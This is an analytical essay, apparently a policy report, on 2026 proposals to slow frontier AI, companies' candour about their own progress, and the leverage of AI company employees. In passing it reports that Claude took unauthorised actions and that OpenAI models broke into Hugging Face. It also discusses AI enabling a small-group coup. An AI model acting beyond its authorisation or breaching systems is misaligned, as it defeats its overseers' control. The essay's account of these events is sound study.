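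*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right.

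This was remarkable from people who rarely agree, but it doesn't count against the race argument, because each company in the table prefers that both slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, pointed to this weakness when he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the whole thing was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, or a stunt before the elections.

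Competition from China was the other difficulty. Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. An agreement among four American companies changes their incentives toward each other, but each still faces the same choice with a rival outside the agreement.

Even that agreement may be illegal. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei had acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*,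 2026). Several executives praising the same essay is fairly thin evidence of a deal, and a company may lawfully slow down on its own. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing details with rivals.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without clearer rules, a leader's legally safest choices are those the company can make alone, and the table suggests the company will avoid those choices.

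### November 2026: one company slows down

Anthropic then did slow down alone. In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks and the 14-day wait before new models help with research. He said the pretraining delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei meant his proposals for legislation to apply to other companies too. They include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. He considered two ways a government could slow frontier development. It could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block the training and use of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking models because it encourages companies to build safer technology. A company would then have to do its safety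 work well to move fast, so it would gain less from racing carelessly.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay contradicts the simplest version of the race argument, in which nobody ever slows first. How strongly it does so depends on how much Anthropic gave up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect.

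| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are Lifland's medians, with wide uncertainty. They suggest that the less-noticed 14-day wait could have a considerably larger effect than the delay that made headlines, provided Anthropic continues what is so far an experiment.

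Amodei can reasonably call six weeks "substantial", since the delay could take away much of Anthropic's short lead even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The company can also use the time to improve security before the run begins, a benefit that an estimate of the delay to dangerous AI leaves out. But if one company can give up that much of its lead and postpone dangerous AI by less than a week, unilateral restraint is a very inefficient way to slow AI down.

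Other critics wanted far more. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Lifland thinks the essay is a step in the right direction, but he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei regards a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than any American lead over China can provide.

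Anthropic's finances, however, would make a long pause difficult. In a filing for investors on 2 November, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, and the $81 billion it raised by selling shares would cover about 9% of them. The real burden is lighter because revenue is growing quickly, and Anthropic can use much of the computing power to serve existing customers or for safety research. Still, it needs to keep growing to pay these bills. It can keep selling its existing models during a six-week wait before pretraining, but a year without a new product would be much harder to afford, especially if a rival launched one.

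ABC News noted that the delay came weeks after METR had found Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company can lose six weeks and still be well ahead of its old schedule.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a weaker version of the race argument. Leaders sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI also did when it paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But they have done so for weeks at a time, while continuing most of their research and asking governments to make everyone else slow down too.

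### Whether leaders keep promises and report on themselves accurately

Voluntary restraint is worth more if leaders keep their word. Hassabis had learned long before September how hard it can be to make a promise last. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London laboratory's founders got Google to agree to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published a list of the board's members, and the board lapsed. The founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year.

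DeepMind opened an ethics research unit with outside advisers in 2017, and Google published principles for its AI work in 2018 and created internal reviews to apply them. But these measures left the final decisions with Google's management. Although Hassabis ran DeepMind, he could not get its owner, Google, to accept the independent check he wanted.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It promised in September to bring in outside evaluators and had started working with them by November. It was too optimistic when it said it would not need to pause training if its safety guardrails were followed, but it did pause some in August after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

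Its safety framework keeps changing, however. Anthropic (2023) published the first version that September and brought new versions into force on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research among the recent changes. Some revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but Anthropic was reporting on whether its models had crossed a threshold that it had itself recently changed.

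In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

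The public statement was narrowly true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have pictured a smaller speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

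This looks more like convenient wording than a cover-up. Anthropic gave METR the private version, and Amodei had publicly named AI-driven acceleration as a chief concern in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

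Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable safety reason, though the redactions also protect trade secrets. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them, so readers had an independent assessment without most of that evidence.

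Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its investor filing to say it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on what it had observed in current ones.

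## Why employees have leverage, and the case for and against using it

A chief executive can order a training run but needs employees to carry it out. They choose the data, write the tests, keep the computers running and report the results. They influence frontier AI through the many small choices in this work, and by pressuring their leaders when they disagree.

### Influence through ordinary work

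Employees who prepare training data decide which answers a model should imitate, and those who design tests decide what the company will notice about it. A chief executive sees few of these choices. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that technology takes on the values of the people who design it, whether or not they intend it to, and that AI researchers and engineers are therefore political actors. Reis argues from theory and past examples, and doesn't try to measure how much any particular choice matters.

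Employees' leverage is clearest in the documents that set out how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Amanda Askell, a philosopher employed by the company, led the writing. Whoever drafts such a document has to decide, for example, when a model should refuse a request or how far it should defer to the company that made it. Leaders approve the text, but the drafters have considerable influence over which questions leaders see and how those questions are presented.

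In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade writes that even fairly new hires can affect which features a company prioritises and how it tests a model. They can do this without winning an argument with management. But leaders decide which model to build. An employee who makes a test stricter may still have no say over whether the company trains a model ten times larger next year. Outsiders also rarely know which employee made a choice, or why.

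### Exit, voice and refusal

To change the larger decisions, employees need leverage, meaning the ability to change a decision by creating problems for the people who make it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Employees can also refuse particular work while keeping their jobs, a kind of voice that sets the company back immediately. Petitions and unions let many employees speak at once.

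A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about the problem may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty matters in Hirschman's account because it keeps some of them inside and arguing for longer.

Employees used both at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. He resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, two colleagues who were staying then publicly confirmed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning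 superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

A company can dismiss one resignation as the view of one unhappy person, but this is harder when its own head of alignment science agrees. Coxon's resignation gave his colleagues an occasion to speak, and their support made it more influential. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown five days after Coxon's post, but he gave other reasons, so the resignation may have had little effect on the timing.

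### Why researchers are hard to replace

The venture capitalist's commentary for Brookings explains that AI companies have far fewer people to hire from than most technology companies, where thousands could fill most jobs. An AI technologist once told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but few people can push the frontier further, and the work often calls for a doctorate or similar training. Doctorates take years, so when companies want more researchers than exist, they mostly bid up the pay of existing ones.

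AI companies have bid up top researchers' pay a long way. The commentary, written in early 2025, mentions packages of $5 million a year or more for standout researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite researchers. A company that pays so much for one person presumably expects to suffer badly if that person goes to a rival. Employers can often keep people by making them wait years for their shares, but Curi reports that top researchers get favourable terms on this too.

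These figures describe a small elite. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and most could not worry an executive by threatening to leave on their own. Even the elite have limited leverage, because leaders control the budget for training models, and the Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Some people have resigned after discovering how little they could change, and others with similar ideas have replaced them.

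Still, leaders do seem to listen. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. People close to the companies said executives were also reacting to a public backlash and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable. Executives increasingly had their own reasons to do what researchers wanted, so the researchers' influence is hard to judge.

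### November 2023: OpenAI's staff reverse its board

The biggest use of employee leverage so far had nothing to do with slowing down AI development. In late 2023, OpenAI's controlling nonprofit board consisted of Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

The attempt to remove Altman began partly with an insider. Toner testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, and she spoke of lies, resistance to oversight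 and worries among senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At the time of the attempt, Fortune (2023) cited anonymous sources who described a quarrel between Altman and Sutskever over how fast to turn AI into products.

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Brockman quit the same day, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki. McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup".

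On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)). Sutskever, who had publicly apologised that day for his part in the dismissal, also signed.

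The remaining directors held out at first, prepared to test whether employees would really leave, but then gave way. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately, and he agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

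The threat was unusually credible because almost everyone had signed, and Microsoft's offer meant they had much less to lose by leaving. If they had left, the board would have kept the models but lost nearly all the people who knew how to improve them. Staff did not win alone, though, since investors also wanted Altman back and some were considering legal action against the board.

The 97% figure probably overstates how many employees sincerely backed Altman. His dismissal endangered a deal that would have let employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI. Toner later said that many staff feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But the board had explained itself very badly, and employees could reasonably think, as their letter put it, that the directors had "undermined our mission and company".

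Whatever their reasons, employees defeated the board that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. By the end of 2024 the company had disbanded both her team, which studied readiness for artificial general intelligence, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. The revolt may not have caused this, but it removed two directors who might have objected. Employees' greatest success is therefore evidence against the view that giving them power makes companies more careful.

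### How automation could weaken the threat

Employees have this power because companies can't do without them, and the companies are working to change that. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely observes that researchers at leading AI companies spend their time trying to make themselves obsolete. He writes that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage first, and everyone else will lose theirs afterward.

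If 30% of the researchers at a hypothetical company stop work and AI can immediately take over a fifth of their tasks, the company's research output falls by 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. If AI can take over four fifths of their tasks, output falls by 0.30 × 0.20, or only 6%. In general, if a share *s* of the researchers stop and AI can cover a share *a* of their tasks, output falls by *s*(1 − *a*). Once AI can cover four fifths of the tasks, even a walkout by every researcher would reduce output by only 20%, less than the 24% lost when 30% stopped and AI could cover a fifth.

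This treats research tasks as interchangeable, so that the company can finish some while leaving others undone. Much research doesn't work like that. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a chain of steps in which researchers design an improvement, build a way to test it, find its faults and add it to a training run. Failure at any step can hold up the rest. As AI takes over more of the work, the tasks it does worst take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

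In the extreme case, every project needs human tasks in a fixed proportion to other work, and researchers already spend all their time on those tasks. If 30% of the researchers stop working, the company completes 30% fewer projects, however much of the other work AI does.

| Share of tasks AI can cover | Output lost if tasks are interchangeable | Output lost if human tasks are the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
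| 20% | 24% | 30% |
| 80% | 6% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Real companies fall somewhere between the two assumptions in these columns. Under the first, employees' leverage falls steadily. Under the second, it stays high until AI can do the last human tasks, then disappears, perhaps with little warning. Leverage also depends on who stops working. A few people who know how to run a very large training job could do more damage by stopping than a far larger group of other employees.

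The calculation also leaves out what the company does with idle resources. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it gave to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If researchers refuse to work on one project, the company may likewise shift its resources to others.

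OpenAI's latest figures show that the share of work AI can do might rise quickly. In October, its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users.

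It would be a mistake to put 46% straight into the formula, because it is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, probably ones that suited the agents. In the September post, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

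A figure from Anthropic fits the formula better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites the company's report that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If tasks are interchangeable, the loss from a 30% walkout would have dropped from almost 30% to about 22% in those five months. Anthropic's researchers still had most of their leverage in August, but it was shrinking fast.

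Employees' leverage could shrink much further. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. They may also hire fewer beginners. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

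A company that needs fewer employees has fewer people who might refuse an outrageous order. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, argues that although traditional coups required many conspirators, a small group with highly advanced AI might manage one. A chief executive planning something illegal today has to involve engineers who could say no or call a journalist. If AI systems did the engineering, the plan might depend on whether those systems would refuse.

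Automation could have the opposite effect outside the companies. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that sudden, widespread job losses could turn labour movements against advanced AI and create support for an international ban. Gradual losses would be less likely to, because displaced workers might find new jobs or blame themselves. Such opposition wouldn't restore AI researchers' leverage, and it might come after the dangerous systems already existed.

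### What employees can contribute

The best reason to listen to employees is their close knowledge of the work. They know, for instance, which test the company rushed. The Brookings commentary adds that they can tell which fixes might help and which would backfire, and that they can act faster than a legislature. But each employee sees only part of the company. A specialist in biological risk may know no more than a careful outsider about the security of the model weights.

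Employees' early warnings are more useful on some subjects than on others. Nolan compares Hubinger's 10% with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's number is therefore close to one that researchers across the field had given four years earlier. The public learned more from his statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, because an insider is much better placed to know that.

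Employees can also stop things because a company needs many of them to do anything new, and the commentary suggests that a small number of committed staff can influence a project. This leverage is strongest against orders that most people would find shocking. It is weaker against gradual changes, such as a slightly shorter round of testing before each release, because no single step seems worth a fight. Leaders can weaken this check by hiring people who won't object, and the commentary urges staff to resist pressure to recruit only "true believers".

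### Objections to employee power

The public did not elect AI researchers, and pointing out that it did not elect the chief executives either only shows that both groups have the same problem. A few thousand unusually well-paid people should not decide how much risk everyone else takes, however conscientious they are.

Employees are also self-selected. People who think it wrong to build frontier AI mostly never apply, so broad agreement among staff that the work should continue is weak evidence of what the public would accept. The same selection makes their alarm more informative. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they lost trust in their leaders.

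Employees can also have a financial conflict of interest. The Brookings commentary suggests that they have less reason than leaders to maximise the value of company stock, but some still have a strong reason to do so. At the Musk trial, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam confirmed under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar (2026)). A researcher with such a stake may honestly come to believe that the company should carry on. The best reply is that a stake makes an employee's warning more credible, because the employee has something to lose by giving it, but this doesn't apply to an employee who says that everything is fine.

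Staff also disagree among themselves. In 2023 Sutskever helped remove the chief executive and then signed the letter demanding his return. When employees are divided, the few who post most often can appear to speak for everyone. These divisions frustrate governments. Officials complained to Curi that AI companies sometimes opposed proposals and sometimes supported them, and one person close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. A company is harder to negotiate with when its staff can upset any agreement, but a government might prefer that to an agreement the staff would quietly fail to carry out.

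The access that lets employees give warnings also lets them leak. An employee who believes the public is in danger could release research secrets that help a less careful developer, or even copy the weights. But employees can usually give a useful warning without releasing such material. For example, the remarks that Nolan quotes from Hubinger and Marks contain nothing that would help anyone build a model.

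### A check on decisions, or the power to make them

The strength of these objections depends largely on how much power employees would have. One proposal would let employees act as a check by refusing work, delaying a release or alerting someone with authority. Another would give them the final say over what the company trains and sells. Employees need much less democratic legitimacy to act as a check, because someone else still makes the decision and is accountable for it.

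Mistakes employees make when acting as a check are also usually easier to correct, because the company can still release a model they wrongly delayed. That is a reason to let a fairly small group delay a release, but to demand far more before letting any group of employees force one through. But delay can make others less safe, as it would if staff refused to help fix a security flaw or to supply a model to people defending hospitals from hackers.

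A strong enough check on a company's leaders becomes, in practice, the power to decide. OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board in 2023, yet they effectively chose the chief executive and removed directors who opposed their choice. The Brookings commentary proposes more orderly arrangements, such as works councils and an employee representative on the board. These would at least make clear who speaks for the staff and how they were chosen, which was unclear when 747 people signed a letter in the days after Altman's dismissal.

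### Should a worried researcher stay or leave?

*Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on an online forum, urges all AI lab employees to quit. One commenter disagreed, despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%. The commenter argued that the company would probably replace a worried researcher with someone almost as good at the work who cared far less about the danger, so humanity was better off if the researcher stayed and pressed for a pause when many colleagues would join in. The author replied that the time for a pause had already come, and that a strike by expensive AI researchers would attract too much attention for the company to fire them.

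The replacement argument depends on how easily the company can fill the post. If it quickly finds someone 90% as productive, it loses a tenth of one person's output, and the staff lose a critic. If the post stays empty for a year, the company loses a year of that person's work. So the argument is weakest for the scarce researchers who have the most leverage. They can't consistently claim to be irreplaceable when dealing with their managers while believing that their leaving would make no difference.

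The effect of leaving also depends on the job. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses work that was making its models more capable, but when a safety researcher leaves, it loses some of the work meant to make them safe, unless the researcher can continue elsewhere. Some can, and 不懂经 notes that former employees have founded independent auditing organisations such as AVERI. Others need access to the newest models, which few outsiders have. Critics of staying reply that companies use safety research to justify building the next model, and that some of it, such as training models on human feedback, made chatbots far easier to sell.

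Where a researcher goes next also matters. When Coxon first quit, he left OpenAI for a competitor. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI. According to the Brookings commentary, such start-ups can show that a different approach is viable and put pressure on the old employer. But they also add competitors to the race, and Anthropic became one of the strongest.

Some researchers stay so they can sound the alarm when things become really dangerous. To do that, they need to be senior enough to see the evidence and willing to risk losing their access by speaking. They also have to recognise when that point has come, and there may never be a single event that makes it obvious. Several of the former employees in the New York Magazine interviews had tried to change things from within. According to 不懂经's summary, leaders listened carefully, promised to change and did not act.

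Whether a researcher should stay at a company may depend on what they hope to change there. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a military contract, but he doesn't expect them to divert the companies from their main aim. He sees that aim as making people in general obsolete, starting with the full automation of AI research. A researcher who wants stricter tests, or wants the company to turn down one customer, has a fair chance of getting that from inside. There is much less reason to stay for those who think the company should stop building frontier models altogether, and the leverage they are saving for later may be gone by the time they need it.

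## What employees have demanded together and what they obtained

When employees of AI companies have acted together, they have usually tried to stop their employer from selling to a military, and much less often to change which models the company trains. Most of the early protests took place at Google, where staff won their best-known victory in 2018.

### Google, from Project Maven to the sit-ins

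Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to analyse images from drones, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to pull Google out of the project and promise that it would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Within two months Google told staff it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, writes that the employees' objections contributed to the decision.

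The project continued after Google withdrew. Nolan writes that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, while Lovely names Palantir. Lovely adds that the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. In early 2025, less than seven years after adopting its principles, Google dropped their ban on applications "likely to cause harm". Google had bought Hassabis's laboratory on the condition that no military would ever use its technology, but he defended the change. He cited geopolitical uncertainty and said companies needed to work with governments.

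A later protest at Google went much worse for the participants. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices to demand that Google give up the contract. Google kept it and dismissed about 50 people, saying they had disrupted its workplaces.

### Two letters about the Pentagon

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

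Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers withheld their names. The organisers worked for neither company. Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 signers from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI.

The signers saw rivalry between the companies as their main problem, and wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Nolan reports that OpenAI seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected.

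Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. The brief could help a rival company in court, but it did not bind their own employers to anything.

Google was negotiating a similar deal that spring. More than 580 of its employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web. They included 20 directors and vice presidents, and senior DeepMind researchers. Over 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate internal letter demanding that nobody use the lab's research or models to develop weapons or choose targets autonomously. Google signed the deal anyway, which allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of the company's AI in classified work.

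### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London concluded that letters were not enough, and in May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. A recognised union bargains with the employer on behalf of a whole group of workers, including those who never joined. No frontier AI company had a recognised union at the time.

Only existing union members took part in the vote that news reports described as DeepMind's UK staff voting to unionise. Computer Weekly reported that 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind backed the request, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that general employees had not voted. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence of the views of the rest of the London office, which has more than 1,000 people.

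The organisers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore its promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each researcher to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google did not agree, they were considering protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop the work most likely to improve important products such as Gemini, Google's AI model and chatbot. They would continue making minor updates so that managers didn't notice.

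Google turned down the request on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. Reuters (2026) explained that if talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can make an employer recognise a union.

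More than six months later, the staff had still not voted. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that an election was coming soon and that the union would bargain for about 1,200 people if more of them voted yes than no. The organisers hope that over half the office will vote. If just over 600 people vote, the union could win with a little more than 300 votes, or about a quarter of the staff.

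Even if the union wins the ballot, it could still have to persuade or threaten Google to get a right of moral refusal. In May, Google said it had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Steinhorn says management now argues that employees can negotiate only over matters like these, and not over which contracts the company accepts. The law helps Google because, when the authorities impose recognition on a British employer, it covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add something else.

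The organisers have some leverage. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had been reluctant to push too hard against them, especially after the researcher Sofia Liguori resigned and publicly criticised DeepMind's military contracts. The company also worries about losing scarce researchers. Some employees want to organise now, before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable.

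Unions remain rare in the industry. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with 10% in other occupations. In November, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new British law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### Pacing the Frontier

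On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of AI development. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The statement warned that this automation might make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control the resulting systems.

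Their single request was that the US government back an international effort to create technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society might need "the option to buy time".

The signers made a modest request. They wanted a pause to be possible later, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they proposed no speed limit or date. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

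The statement doesn't specify the tools, but their main purpose would be to let each party check that the others had slowed down. Some experts told Nolan that an international deal could resemble nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on every side.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, more than 1,200 a day later, and 1,324 by a later count. The total grew by only about 17% after the first day, so the organisers had evidently reached most of the signatories before publication or within hours of it.

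| Employer | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

OpenAI's 330 signers were about 7% of its staff, compared with the 97% who signed the letter demanding Altman's return. All the signers were self-selected, so the statement doesn't show what most employees of these companies think.

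The signers were unusually senior. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, all chief scientists or the equivalent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also signed. So did Kaplan's fellow Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, and Amodei, the only chief executive of a large developer among the first twenty names on the list.

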